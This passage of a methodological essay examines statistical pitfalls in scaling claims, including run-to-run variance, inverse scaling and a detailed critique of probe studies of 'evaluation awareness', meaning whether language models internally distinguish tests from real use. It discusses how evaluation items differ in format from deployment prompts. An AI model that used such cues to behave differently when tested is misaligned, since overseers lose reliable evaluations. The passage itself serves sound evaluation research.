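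The distribution of scores behind these curves changed more gradually. On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score, the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy, and the average score of those runs all rose more smoothly. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where a cluster of successful runs suddenly appeared.

Zhao and colleagues interpret that step as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs just above the minimum still failed, so a researcher who did only one run per size could easily overestimate it.

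The clusters could have come from exact-match scoring, which counts an answer with one wrong digit as completely wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously as a model improves. The addition runs still formed two clusters at the same model sizes as before, but the failed counting runs were more spread out.

### Restarting part of a language model

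Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training the whole model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They describe 80 restarts for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger model's results across mixtures.

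When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around 25 percent or higher. The clusters at 10 percent also appeared in the loss, and a test for more than one peak gave p < 0.001.

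The larger model consistently reached about 25 percent or more with the 10 percent mixture. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they also trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two, so the longer training may have contributed. Like repeated fine-tuning, the restarts do not capture variation from the original pretraining.

The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, even though their MMLU scores formed clusters. A normal training loss therefore doesn't rule out that a run is, by chance, unusually weak at one particular ability.

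Another experiment shows how a single run can make performance appear to fall as models grow. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, then tested them on sentences that require the correct grammatical rule. Three-layer models scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned a simpler, incorrect rule. A researcher with one run of each size would usually see a large improvement, but occasionally a drop to zero.

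### A falling ladder with a rising probability

Suppose a probe scores 0.9 if the model has learned a property and 0.6 if it hasn't. The probability that a model learns the property is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at four model sizes. A researcher has one run of each size.

The scores never drop only if every failure comes before every success, which can happen in five ways.

| Successful sizes | Probability |
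|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0105 |
| Largest only | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.0945 |
| Two largest | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.2205 |
| Three largest | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.2205 |
| All four | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.0945 |

The probabilities of the outcomes with no drop add up to 0.64, so 36 percent of such ladders of model sizes show a drop even though the probability of success rises at every step. With ten runs per size, the average score still drops at some step in 30 percent of ladders. But each extra failure lowers the average by only 0.03, whereas a drop between single runs is always 0.3.

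Zhao and colleagues measured task performance, so applying their finding to probe scores is an inference. A probe may find information that a network has not learned to use, so task scores may form two clusters even if probe scores do not. In *PolyPythias*, probe scores varied little between most runs of the same size, but the gender-bias scores of the 25 BERT models varied a great deal. A researcher therefore has to measure the variation for the specific property being studied.

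### Successful runs that keep improving

In one of the counting experiments, Zhao and colleagues made the layers of a four-layer model wider. Average accuracy did fall before recovering, but the average among runs with at least 50 percent accuracy kept rising. The dip occurred because a smaller share of runs reached 50 percent.

Suppose that as models grow, the share of successful runs falls from 80 to 50 percent while the accuracy of those runs rises from 80 to 90 percent. If failed runs score zero, average accuracy across all runs falls from 64 to 45 percent.

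Zhao and colleagues call the U-shaped average an artifact of the probability of success. That is a little misleading, because the probability changed with width. With 250 runs, the standard error of the share of successes is at most 3.2 percentage points, so a large fall can't be chance. Wider models were better when training succeeded, but over part of the range, training succeeded less often as width increased. A developer who can do only one run has to consider both the chance that training succeeds and how good the model is if it does.

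The direction of the trend also depended on how the model grew. Adding layers at a fixed width improved average accuracy, so a model family that adds layers at one step and width at the next could show a dip that isn't due to size alone.

### Testing the largest drop

Suppose a researcher probes five sizes of one model family on the same 800 items, and the accuracies are 62, 70, 76, 69 and 71 percent. The largest drop is seven points, from the third size to the fourth.

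McNemar's test can check whether item noise explains the drop. Suppose the two probes disagree on 240 items, and the smaller model's probe gets 148 of them right. The one-sided p-value is then about 0.0002.

But the researcher chose this pair because it had the largest drop. There are four pairs of adjacent sizes, so a Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by four, giving about 0.0008. If the researcher had searched all four pairs for each of 20 concepts, the correction would multiply the p-value by 80, giving about 0.015. Either way, item noise is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

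The test does not rule out an unlucky run, because it treats the two models as fixed. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of three points, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(2 × 0.03² + 0.3/800) = 0.047.

The second term is the item noise when two probes disagree on 30 percent of 800 items. A drop of seven points is then only 1.5 standard deviations, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.07, or 0.27 after correcting for the choice of pair.

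New training runs at the two sizes would give a better answer. The researcher chose this pair because of the original runs, so the test must use only the new ones, and it then needs no correction for that choice. With the same three-point standard deviation, a test with about four new runs per size would detect a true seven-point drop 90 percent of the time, ignoring item noise.

### Distance from a curve that never falls

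Isotonic regression tests the trend across all model sizes at once. It finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from the scores. Whenever a score is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no value is lower than the one before it.

In the example, the third and fourth scores average 72.5. The fifth score, 71, is lower, so the method merges all three into their average, 72.

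| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 62 | 70 | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| Closest non-decreasing curve (%) | 62 | 70 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Difference (points) | 0 | 0 | 4 | −3 | −1 |

The distance from the curve is D = 4² + 3² + 1² = 26. To get a p-value, the researcher simulates many ladders in which every size has the same true score, adds realistic noise and calculates D for each. A flat trend is the right choice because, of all the trends that never fall, it makes a large D from noise most likely.

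D reaches 26 in about 0.3 percent of simulated ladders if the items are the only source of noise, and in about 44 percent if training runs also vary by three points. So the dip is real for these five models, but it is weak evidence about new models trained the same way.

Shuffling the five scores would not test for the dip. More than three-quarters of the possible orders have a D of at least 26, because most orders of these scores are further from a steady rise than the observed one.

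Unlike the test on one pair, isotonic regression doesn't require the researcher to choose where the drop is. It can also detect a decline spread over several sizes. But it requires an estimate of the variation between runs, which a study with only one run per size can't provide.

### Drops in families of vision-language models

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for such drops in models that answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions and compared each pair of sizes within a family, topic by topic. They counted a drop when a topic had at least 20 questions and the smaller model alone got at least five more of them right than the larger model alone did.

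Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, but item noise could explain many of them. If the smaller model wins ten of the disputed questions and loses five, the result counts as a case, but its one-sided p-value is 0.15. Only 133 of the 375 cases had a p-value below 0.05, even before correction for multiple comparisons. Saxena and colleagues call the p-values exploratory because they selected the cases using the same data.

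Small changes between model sizes are easy to overinterpret. On 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, the eight InternVL models scored, in order of size, 27.6, 48.3, 44.8, 31.0, 51.7, 58.6, 62.1 and 27.6 percent. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such rises and falls reflect different strengths at different sizes. But the drop from 48.3 to 44.8 percent is a difference of one question, and each score has a standard error of up to nine percentage points. The largest model missed ten questions that the second largest answered correctly, and the reverse never happened, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.001. That would be much stronger evidence if this were a single planned comparison, but a search of 10,434 comparisons could produce about ten such results by chance.

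The strongest reversals are very unlikely to be due to chance. On a test of detecting manipulated images, the two-billion-parameter InternVL model correctly answered 30 questions that the 30-billion-parameter model got wrong, and the opposite never happened. If the two models were equally accurate, the probability of this result would be about one in a billion.

A difference in architecture or training is a more likely explanation. The larger model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only part of its network, about three billion parameters, for each token. Excluding all such models left 193 cases. Even then, models of different sizes within a family could differ in their training data or in the component that processes images, and each size had only one training run.

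A drop in score as models grow is more likely to be real if it appears in several model families. Scores dropped in all four families on questions that require combining several views of a scene, and it would be surprising if unlucky runs caused all of these drops. But a family counted if the score dropped between any two of its sizes, so the drops may not have occurred at similar sizes. The smallest model beat the largest by at least five questions in only nine of 666 comparisons.

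### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

The best-known real reversals come from a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse (inverse scaling). McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners among 99 submissions. They also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that no task could win just because of the quirks of one model family. For most winning tasks, the trend held in the majority of model series, so a single unlucky training run or recipe is unlikely to explain it.

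One task added "not" to ordinary questions to make new ones, such as "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models scored about as well as chance, and many larger ones scored worse. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models can do worse when a task contains an easier "distractor" task, which here is answering the question without the "not". Their other proposed causes are a preference for memorized text over instructions, imitation of errors in the training data, and misleading examples in the prompt.

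Many of these trends turned again at larger sizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn the distractor task and only large models learn to ignore it, but they did not test this explanation.

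A U shape doesn't always mean that the largest model does well. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model was no better than the smallest. The exact shape is also uncertain because there were only four sizes, each run once. If size made no difference, six of the 24 possible orders of four scores would fall and then rise, so a quarter of tasks would look U-shaped by chance. The results on the six tasks also come from the same four models, so they aren't independent.

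GPT-4, released in 2023, did well on a task about judging bets, on which earlier models had got worse as they grew, but poorly on one that asks for a new ending to a famous phrase. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether it belonged in the same series of increasing model sizes as its predecessors.

The direction could also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to it, scaling became U-shaped or flat on the four tasks where PaLM had still shown inverse scaling. These results all concern the models' answers, and a probe might still find the right answer in the activations of a model that gives the wrong one.

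Some later papers use "inverse scaling" in a different sense. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses it to mean that a model becomes less accurate as it reasons for longer, so its results don't show what happens as models grow.

### Smoothing away a real drop

Because rising trends are common, researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real drop as noise. However, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that trends without a clear direction, reversals and sudden jumps are all common too when researchers test language models on specific tasks.

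The choice of fitted curve alone can hide a drop in scores. Straight lines and power laws have no turning point, and isotonic regression never falls, so none of them can show a reversal. Researchers should therefore plot the individual scores along with any fitted curve.

Excluding bad runs can also hide a change of direction. In the counting experiment with wider layers, removing every run below 50 percent accuracy would have turned the U-shaped average into a steady rise. It may be reasonable to exclude a run if its training clearly failed, but the rule shouldn't depend on the probe score and should apply equally to every model size.

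Averaging over items can hide reversals too. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training compute increased, performance fell and then rose on hard questions, while it rose, fell and rose again on easy ones. The opposing trends roughly cancelled at first, so overall performance barely changed until performance on both hard and easy questions began to improve.

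The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may have produced part of this contrast. They measured difficulty using many of the same models whose scores they plotted. If the smallest models guess almost evenly, the more confident models largely determine which questions count as easy. These will then seem to do especially well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, partly by chance. Measuring difficulty with a separate set of models would avoid this.

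A small study may also miss a real drop. In the five-size example, with three points of variation between runs, a drop between two adjacent sizes would have to exceed about ten points to be significant after correction. A true drop of seven points would reach significance only 23 percent of the time. The researcher could report that accuracy was lower at the fourth size than at the third, but not that the drop was noise or that larger models generally do worse.

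## Two studies of evaluation awareness and model size

Two studies of evaluation awareness reached opposite conclusions about model size, although they used the same method, contrast prompts and test items. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, September 2025) reported that awareness rises with size along a power law. In June 2026 Manek found no steady rise in any of three model families and concluded that a simple power law doesn't hold.

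### From 203 questions to a score

Both studies follow Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who studied a single model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The method works as follows:

1. Take 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation? (A) Yes (B) No". Answer each one twice, once with the letter that means "testing" and once with the other letter.
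2. At every layer, record the activations at the answer letter. The probe's direction is the difference of means, "testing" minus "deployment".
3. Run the model on 400 different items from a public benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset. Half are labelled as evaluation and half as deployment. Score each item by projecting its activations onto the direction and averaging over its tokens.
4. Calculate the AUROC at every layer and report the best one.

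In both papers, "evaluation awareness" therefore means only that a direction that separates two answers to questions about being tested also separates two kinds of prompt.

The probe isn't trained on the labels of the 400 items, so it can't overfit them, but the choice of layer does use them. Chaudhary and colleagues also fold the score, reporting the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. Folding is easier to justify here than for an ordinary trained probe. As Manek explains, the direction comes from answer letters but the scores are averages over whole prompts, so nobody can say in advance which class of items will score higher.

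Nguyen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.816 for their probe at layer 23 of 80. Random directions at the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation rather than relying on superficial differences between the items.

### A power law over 15 models

Chaudhary and colleagues applied this method to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They describe a clear power law across 15 models from four families, but the paper's text gives no exponent or margin of error.

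*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reanalyses both studies from their released files. It reports a correlation of 0.60 between score and size in the 15 models, so size accounts for 36 percent of the variation in scores. If the models were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from 0.13 to 0.85. This is evidence that scores rise with size in this set of models, but "predictably" is a strong word for that relationship.

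The number of models is itself unclear. Outside the Qwen family, which the main analysis excludes, the paper names only ten.

| Family | Sizes named (billions of parameters) | Pairs of sizes within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | 10 |
| Phi-3 | 3.6, 14 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 0 |

The other five could be Qwen models, or models that the paper doesn't list. The difference matters, because a correlation of 0.60 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.02 with 15 independent models and about 0.07 with ten. (The correlation over the ten might also be different.)

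The table also shows that the study can reveal little about trends within families, because 10 of the 12 pairs come from Gemma 3. Chaudhary and colleagues call the largest Gemma 3 model an outlier and suggest that safety training may have suppressed its response to evaluation cues. The claim that awareness scales consistently in four families therefore rests mostly on comparisons between families, which also differ in their training data and methods.

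The input format also differed between families, because each model received its developer's own chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried three templates on GPT-OSS, the developer's template gave a much higher score than the other two. They took this as support for using the default templates, but it also means that part of the difference between two families could come from their templates.

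The best-layer score favours deeper models, but when Noël subtracted an estimate of the score that chance and the choice of layer would produce, the correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The correction removed about 30 percent of a typical model's score, but it removed nearly as much from small models as from large ones.

Extrapolation is a more serious problem. The score is a distance from 0.5, so it can't exceed 0.5, but a rising power law has no upper limit. Suppose the score is 0.15 at one billion parameters and 0.30 at 64 billion. The power law through those two points is 0.15·N^(1/6), with N in billions. It reaches 0.5 at about 1.4 trillion parameters and predicts impossible scores for anything larger. The true curve has to bend before that point, and these data aren't enough to locate the bend.

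### Leaving out Qwen

Chaudhary and colleagues tested several Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, then removed them from the main analysis. They say they did this because the smaller models "exhibited unusually strong awareness", in layers that didn't match the other families. They connect this with earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training (contamination). They put the Qwen results in an appendix, where they acknowledge that the scores do not rise with model size, contrary to their hypothesis.

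Qwen seems to have been part of the plan from the start, although it is missing from the main result. The abstract of a forum post about the study, *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, still describes a plan to examine models "from the Qwen and LLaMA families".

Removing a family because of its results makes a false trend more likely. Suppose size has no effect, so each family is as likely to fall as to rise. The chance that four families chosen in advance all rise is 1/16, or 6 percent. If a researcher tests five families and may drop one that falls, the chance that all the remaining families rise is 6/32, or 19 percent. A reader who sees only four families would calculate 6 percent.

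Contamination can justify excluding a model, but there should be evidence for it other than the unwelcome score. Chaudhary and colleagues did not test for contamination on these items. They also kept the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, whose best layer was the third, even though they compare this oddity to that of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose best layer was the second.

Manek checked for contamination in two ways. The first check gave each model the beginning of 50 test questions and compared its continuation with the real one. The overlap was low for all 11 models and no clearer in Qwen than in the other families. The second measured how predictable the test items were for each model compared with other items from the same benchmark. The test items were less predictable for every model, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. This check is weak because, as Noël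 points out, it compares multiple-choice questions with free-form text. Neither check can rule out that Qwen learned about AI evaluations more generally.

Noël also tried 36 sets of contrast prompts on four Qwen 2.5 models. The small models outscored the large ones with 18 of the sets. Contamination is a property of the model, so it should raise the small models' scores with every set. High scores for small Qwen models are therefore poor evidence of contamination, although the result doesn't disprove it.

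### Eleven models in three families

Manek included Qwen and tested more sizes per family. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy when Manek asked it directly whether an item came from an evaluation or from real use.

| Model | Best-layer AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
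| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

Manek calls the trend non-monotonic in Qwen and inverse in Gemma. For Qwen, Spearman's coefficient between size and AUROC is −0.09 (exact two-sided p = 0.92), so there is no sign of a consistent trend. Gemma's AUROC falls with each increase in size, but the smallest possible two-sided p-value with three sizes is 1/3. Llama has only two sizes, and Manek rightly draws no conclusion about scaling from them.

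A single permutation test can cover all three families if scores are shuffled only within each family. The larger model scores higher in seven of the 19 within-family pairs and lower in 12. Of the 720 × 6 × 2 = 8,640 possible arrangements, 4,312 are at least this lopsided in either direction, so p = 0.50. Despite the striking falls in Gemma and Llama, the results provide no evidence that scores generally fall with size.

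The individual falls are still too large to be noise from the test items. Gemma's AUROC drops by 0.170 from the smallest model to the largest, about 4.6 standard errors if the item errors are independent. This is strong evidence that these particular models differ, but weaker evidence about the effect of size, partly because Google trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models to imitate a larger model but didn't train the 27-billion-parameter one that way.

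Manek also reports that the probe signal is consistently stronger than the models' own answers. The smallest Gemma model is an exception, with a probe AUROC of 0.756 and an answer accuracy of 0.770. The comparison also favours the probe, because an AUROC of 0.711 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 65 percent if the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, and because the probe's best layer was chosen on the test items. In Qwen, probe AUROC tends to fall as answer accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.60, but six models are too few to establish this.

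### The drop at seven billion parameters

The clearest reversal in Qwen is the drop from 0.792 at three billion parameters to 0.690 at seven billion. With 200 items of each kind, the standard errors of the two scores are about 0.023 and 0.026. The drop of 0.102 is about three standard errors of the difference, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002, or 0.008 after correcting for the five adjacent pairs. The evidence against item noise is probably stronger than this, because both scores come from the same items.

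Isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never falls, gives a similar answer. The fitted score is 0.711 for the smallest model and 0.751 for the other five. If the true scores were all equal and the test items were the only source of noise, about 1 percent of sets of six scores would lie at least this far from their fitted curve. If scores also varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 24 percent would. Nobody has measured that variation for this probe, so the drop could be specific to the one training run that Alibaba released.

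The published score for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model is also in doubt. Noël reproduced the published scores of three other Qwen models to within 0.002 but could not reproduce this one. Rebuilding the model's probe from the contrast prompts gave a distance from chance of 0.241 or 0.260, compared with the published 0.190. Those values would shrink the drop from 0.102 to 0.051 or 0.032. A test for item noise can't detect this kind of problem because it holds the procedure fixed.

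Noël then tested how well meaningless directions score. For each contrast question, Noël randomly chose which answer counted as "testing", then rebuilt the direction and searched the layers as before. On the seven-billion-parameter model, these directions averaged 0.203 and 0.220 under two prompt layouts from Manek's released code, both above the published score. Across four Qwen models and both layouts, the meaningless directions reached between 70 and 116 percent of the published scores. No model's original direction beat the meaningless ones by two standard deviations under both layouts.

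These figures are far above what the choice of layer could produce from noise. They are this high because the two kinds of item differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them to some extent. A best-layer AUROC of 0.69 or 0.71 therefore can't be read as a moderate level of awareness.

### The depth of the best layer

Manek's main finding, that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones, can be tested in the same way. In Qwen, Spearman's coefficient between model size and the relative depth of the best layer is −0.54 (two-sided p = 0.30). When within-family pairs from all three families are combined, the larger model's best layer is deeper in seven pairs and shallower in 12. These counts happen to match those for AUROC, so p is again 0.50.

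A test for a steady trend may miss the pattern Manek describes, in which the peak shifts from late to early layers at some model size. The two largest Qwen models have the two earliest best layers in their family, which would happen by chance one time in 15. The largest Gemma model also has the earliest best layer in its family, which would happen by chance one time in three, and both results would occur together one time in 45. But Manek formulated the pattern after seeing the data and set Llama aside as a contrast, so the actual false positive rate is higher than one in 45.

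The best layer is also hard to locate. When many layers have nearly the same AUROC, a few items can determine which layer has the highest. Noël repeatedly resampled the items and found that the best layer ranged across 26 percent of the layers in a typical model and 83 percent in the worst case. Reporting this range would be more informative than reporting a single layer.

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 48 layers, so its peak at a relative depth of 0.021 is at layer 1. Manek numbers the layers from 1 and records activations before each layer's attention step. At layer 1 these are just the embeddings, before any word has affected another. The two versions of a contrast question differ only in the answer letter, so a direction built there can reflect only the embeddings of the letters. If the paper describes its numbering correctly, the model's AUROC of 0.754 depends on which words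 appear in the test items, not on whether the model recognises a test.

Manek tentatively suggests that larger models encode the evaluation context more abstractly and so make it available earlier. But a peak in the first layer or two suggests that the probe is detecting simple differences in vocabulary instead.

### The wording of the contrast prompts

To test how much the contrast prompts matter, Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use. Combining them gave 36 pairs, each wrapped around the same tasks. The table shows the distance from chance for three pairs that share one description of an evaluation. The correlation is with the logarithm of model size.

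| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the first description could have reported a steady rise, while one who chose the third could have reported a fall. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. The correlation of −0.82 is due almost entirely to the smallest model, since the other three scores are practically equal.

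Noël recognises that four points are too few to trust any one correlation, and so split the test items in half many times and compared each pair's slope in the two halves. The slopes had an average correlation of 0.78 between halves, so they mostly reflect the wording and not the choice of items. But the same four models produced the results for both halves, so this can't show that a given wording would produce the same slope after retraining.

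The effect of wording appeared in more than one model family. Across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, the correlations were again a mix of positive and negative, with 67 percent positive in Qwen3 and 83 percent in OLMo-2. These majorities are some evidence of a rise with model size, but all 36 results in each family come from the same few models.

The evidence doesn't support Noël's conclusion that the two studies disagree because of wording. Both studies built their directions from the same 203 questions, so the wording of those questions can't explain the disagreement. Noël also notes that both published correlations lie within the range that the 36 pairs produced, but that range runs from −0.99 to +0.94, which covers nearly every possible correlation. The experiment does show that either study's trend might not hold with different contrast prompts.

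### Test items that look like tests

The items labelled as evaluation are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while the deployment items are real requests from users. Noël trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" pointed to evaluation and "write" to deployment. The checks by Nguyen and colleagues on length and special characters were too crude to detect this difference in wording. The classifier learned from labelled items, so its score isn't directly comparable with the probe's, but it shows that a probe could do well on these items without any information about evaluation itself.

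Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, investigated the same worry by changing prompt formats. A logistic regression probe on the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Devbunova then had another model rewrite chat messages in the style of a benchmark, and the probe classed 94.5 percent of them as evaluation. It classed none of the opening lines from a benchmark of conversations as evaluation. Rewriting chat messages in a formal academic tone made almost no difference, so the probe was responding to the prompt's layout.

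When Devbunova trained the probe on all four kinds of prompt, the error on rewritten chat messages fell to 7.2 percent, and the probe recognised all of the conversational benchmark items. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the probe had learned the context. But every deployment prompt came from one collection of chats and every evaluation prompt from a benchmark, so the probe may instead have learned to recognise the collections.

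Matching the contrast prompts is not enough to solve this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which makes the direction less likely to encode format. But its test data included real chats and standard benchmarks, which still differ in format. A convincing test would need evaluation and deployment items that a word-count classifier can't distinguish.

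A trend in the score across model sizes could therefore come from changes in how models represent format. Larger models might separate multiple-choice questions from requests more or less clearly without being any better or worse at recognising a test.

### Opposite trends from different models

Pooling Manek's 11 models gives a correlation of −0.55 between AUROC and the logarithm of size (p = 0.08), compared with +0.60 for the 15 models of Chaudhary and colleagues. If all the models were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. More likely, the results differ because the studies tested different models, with only Qwen in common.

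The two studies agree on Qwen. Both found that the score does not rise steadily with size and that the best layer of the 32-billion-parameter model is layer 2. This agreement suggests that the two groups measured nearly the same thing, but it isn't independent support for either conclusion, because they probed the same weights with almost the same procedure.

The results from Chaudhary and colleagues show only that larger models tended to have higher best-layer scores on these 400 items in the families they kept. They don't support a law for open-weight models in general, since the researchers had already seen one family that didn't follow it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the power law without that qualification as a reason to expect the problem to get worse with scale.

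Manek's results justify rejecting a law covering every model family, because one solid counterexample is enough and the fall in Gemma 2 is far larger than item noise. They don't show that awareness falls with size or that the best layer moves earlier.

Neither study includes a second training run of any model, so neither can show whether its trend would recur if the developers trained the same models again. The ten runs per size in *PolyPythias* could give a first estimate of how much this score varies between runs. Those models have at most 410 million parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so the estimate might not apply to the models in dispute.

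## Reporting a claim that depends on capability

Chaudhary and colleagues could have described their scores accurately without claiming a law. A researcher can often find the right wording by asking what the study sampled more than once.

| Design | Strongest sentence | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One model | "A linear probe predicts X from this model's activations with 72 percent accuracy on new items of this kind." | "Language models represent X." |
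| Several sizes, one run each | "Among these four models, the probe was more accurate on the largest than on the smallest." | "X scales with model size." |
| Several runs per size | "With this training recipe, average probe accuracy is higher at 410 million parameters than at 70 million." | "X emerges as language models grow." |
| Several families | "Accuracy rose with size in all five families we tested, so rises are probably more common than falls in families like these." | "Future models will carry more X." |

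One run per size can support a stronger claim if there are enough sizes. Each size is a separate training run, so testing many sizes also samples the variation between runs. If accuracy rises with each increase in size across six models, the one-sided p-value is 1/720, and a researcher could write that accuracy tends to rise with size in this model family.

The sentence about families requires at least five families. If size had no effect, scores would still rise in every family one time in 32 with five families and one time in 16 with four. This calculation treats the families as independent, although developers may train their models on much the same text or use one another's models as teachers. The phrase "families like these" is deliberately vague because, as Trott notes, there is no clear principle for choosing a representative sample of language models.

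Trott also lists five ways a finding about one model might hold in another: what a component does, where it sits, when it appears in training, how it relates to other components, and what geometry it has. For a probe, "X is decodable at some layer", "X is most decodable at half depth" and "X becomes decodable by step 1,000" are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence that it holds across models.

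The wording should also make clear which items the accuracy applies to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A fixed probe gives the same answers to the same items every time, so its benchmark accuracy has no margin of error. Researchers nearly always want to make claims about generalized accuracy, which needs a margin of error.

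### Rewriting "scales with capability"

Suppose a researcher trains probes on four models from one family, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and one training run each. The accuracies on 400 held-out items are 0.61, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.72. The researcher announces that X "scales with capability". The claim can be corrected in five steps:

1. Replace "capability" with "parameter count", because the study varied the number of parameters and didn't measure capability.
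2. Replace "scales" with the four scores. The verb suggests a regular curve that continues beyond the largest model, and the third score is lower than the second.
3. State that there was one family and one training run per size.
4. Test the order of the scores. Of the 24 possible orders, four match the predicted rise at least as well as the observed one, so the exact one-sided p-value is 4/24, or 0.17. If the researcher did not predict a rise in advance, the two-sided p-value is 8/24, or 0.33.
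5. Report the difference that the data do establish. The largest model scored 11 points higher than the smallest, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 17.5 points if the item errors are independent.

The result is longer than the original:

"In one model family, with one training run per size, a linear probe for X had accuracies of 0.61, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.72 at 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was 11 points higher for the largest model than for the smallest (95 percent interval 4.5 to 17.5, which accounts only for the choice of items). However, the four scores do not establish a trend with size (exact one-sided p = 0.17; the smallest possible p with four sizes is 0.04)."

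Many readers will see only the abstract, which needs a shorter statement of the claim, such as "Probe accuracy was higher in the largest of four models than in the smallest, but we could not establish a trend with size."

The researcher should name the test in advance. A permutation test on the slope would give a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, for the same scores, because it gives little weight to a reversal of only two points. Someone who tried both tests and reported only the lower p-value would make the evidence look twice as strong.

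### What to publish

Official guidance on such matters is recent, and most of it concerns models' answers rather than probes. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, the agency wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A study of probes across model sizes should publish the following:

- Every size that the researchers ran. If size has no effect, five scores rise in perfect order one time in 120. But if the researchers may leave out any one size, they can show at least four scores in perfect order 17 times in 120, or 14 percent of the time. A reader who saw only those four would calculate 1/24, or 4 percent.
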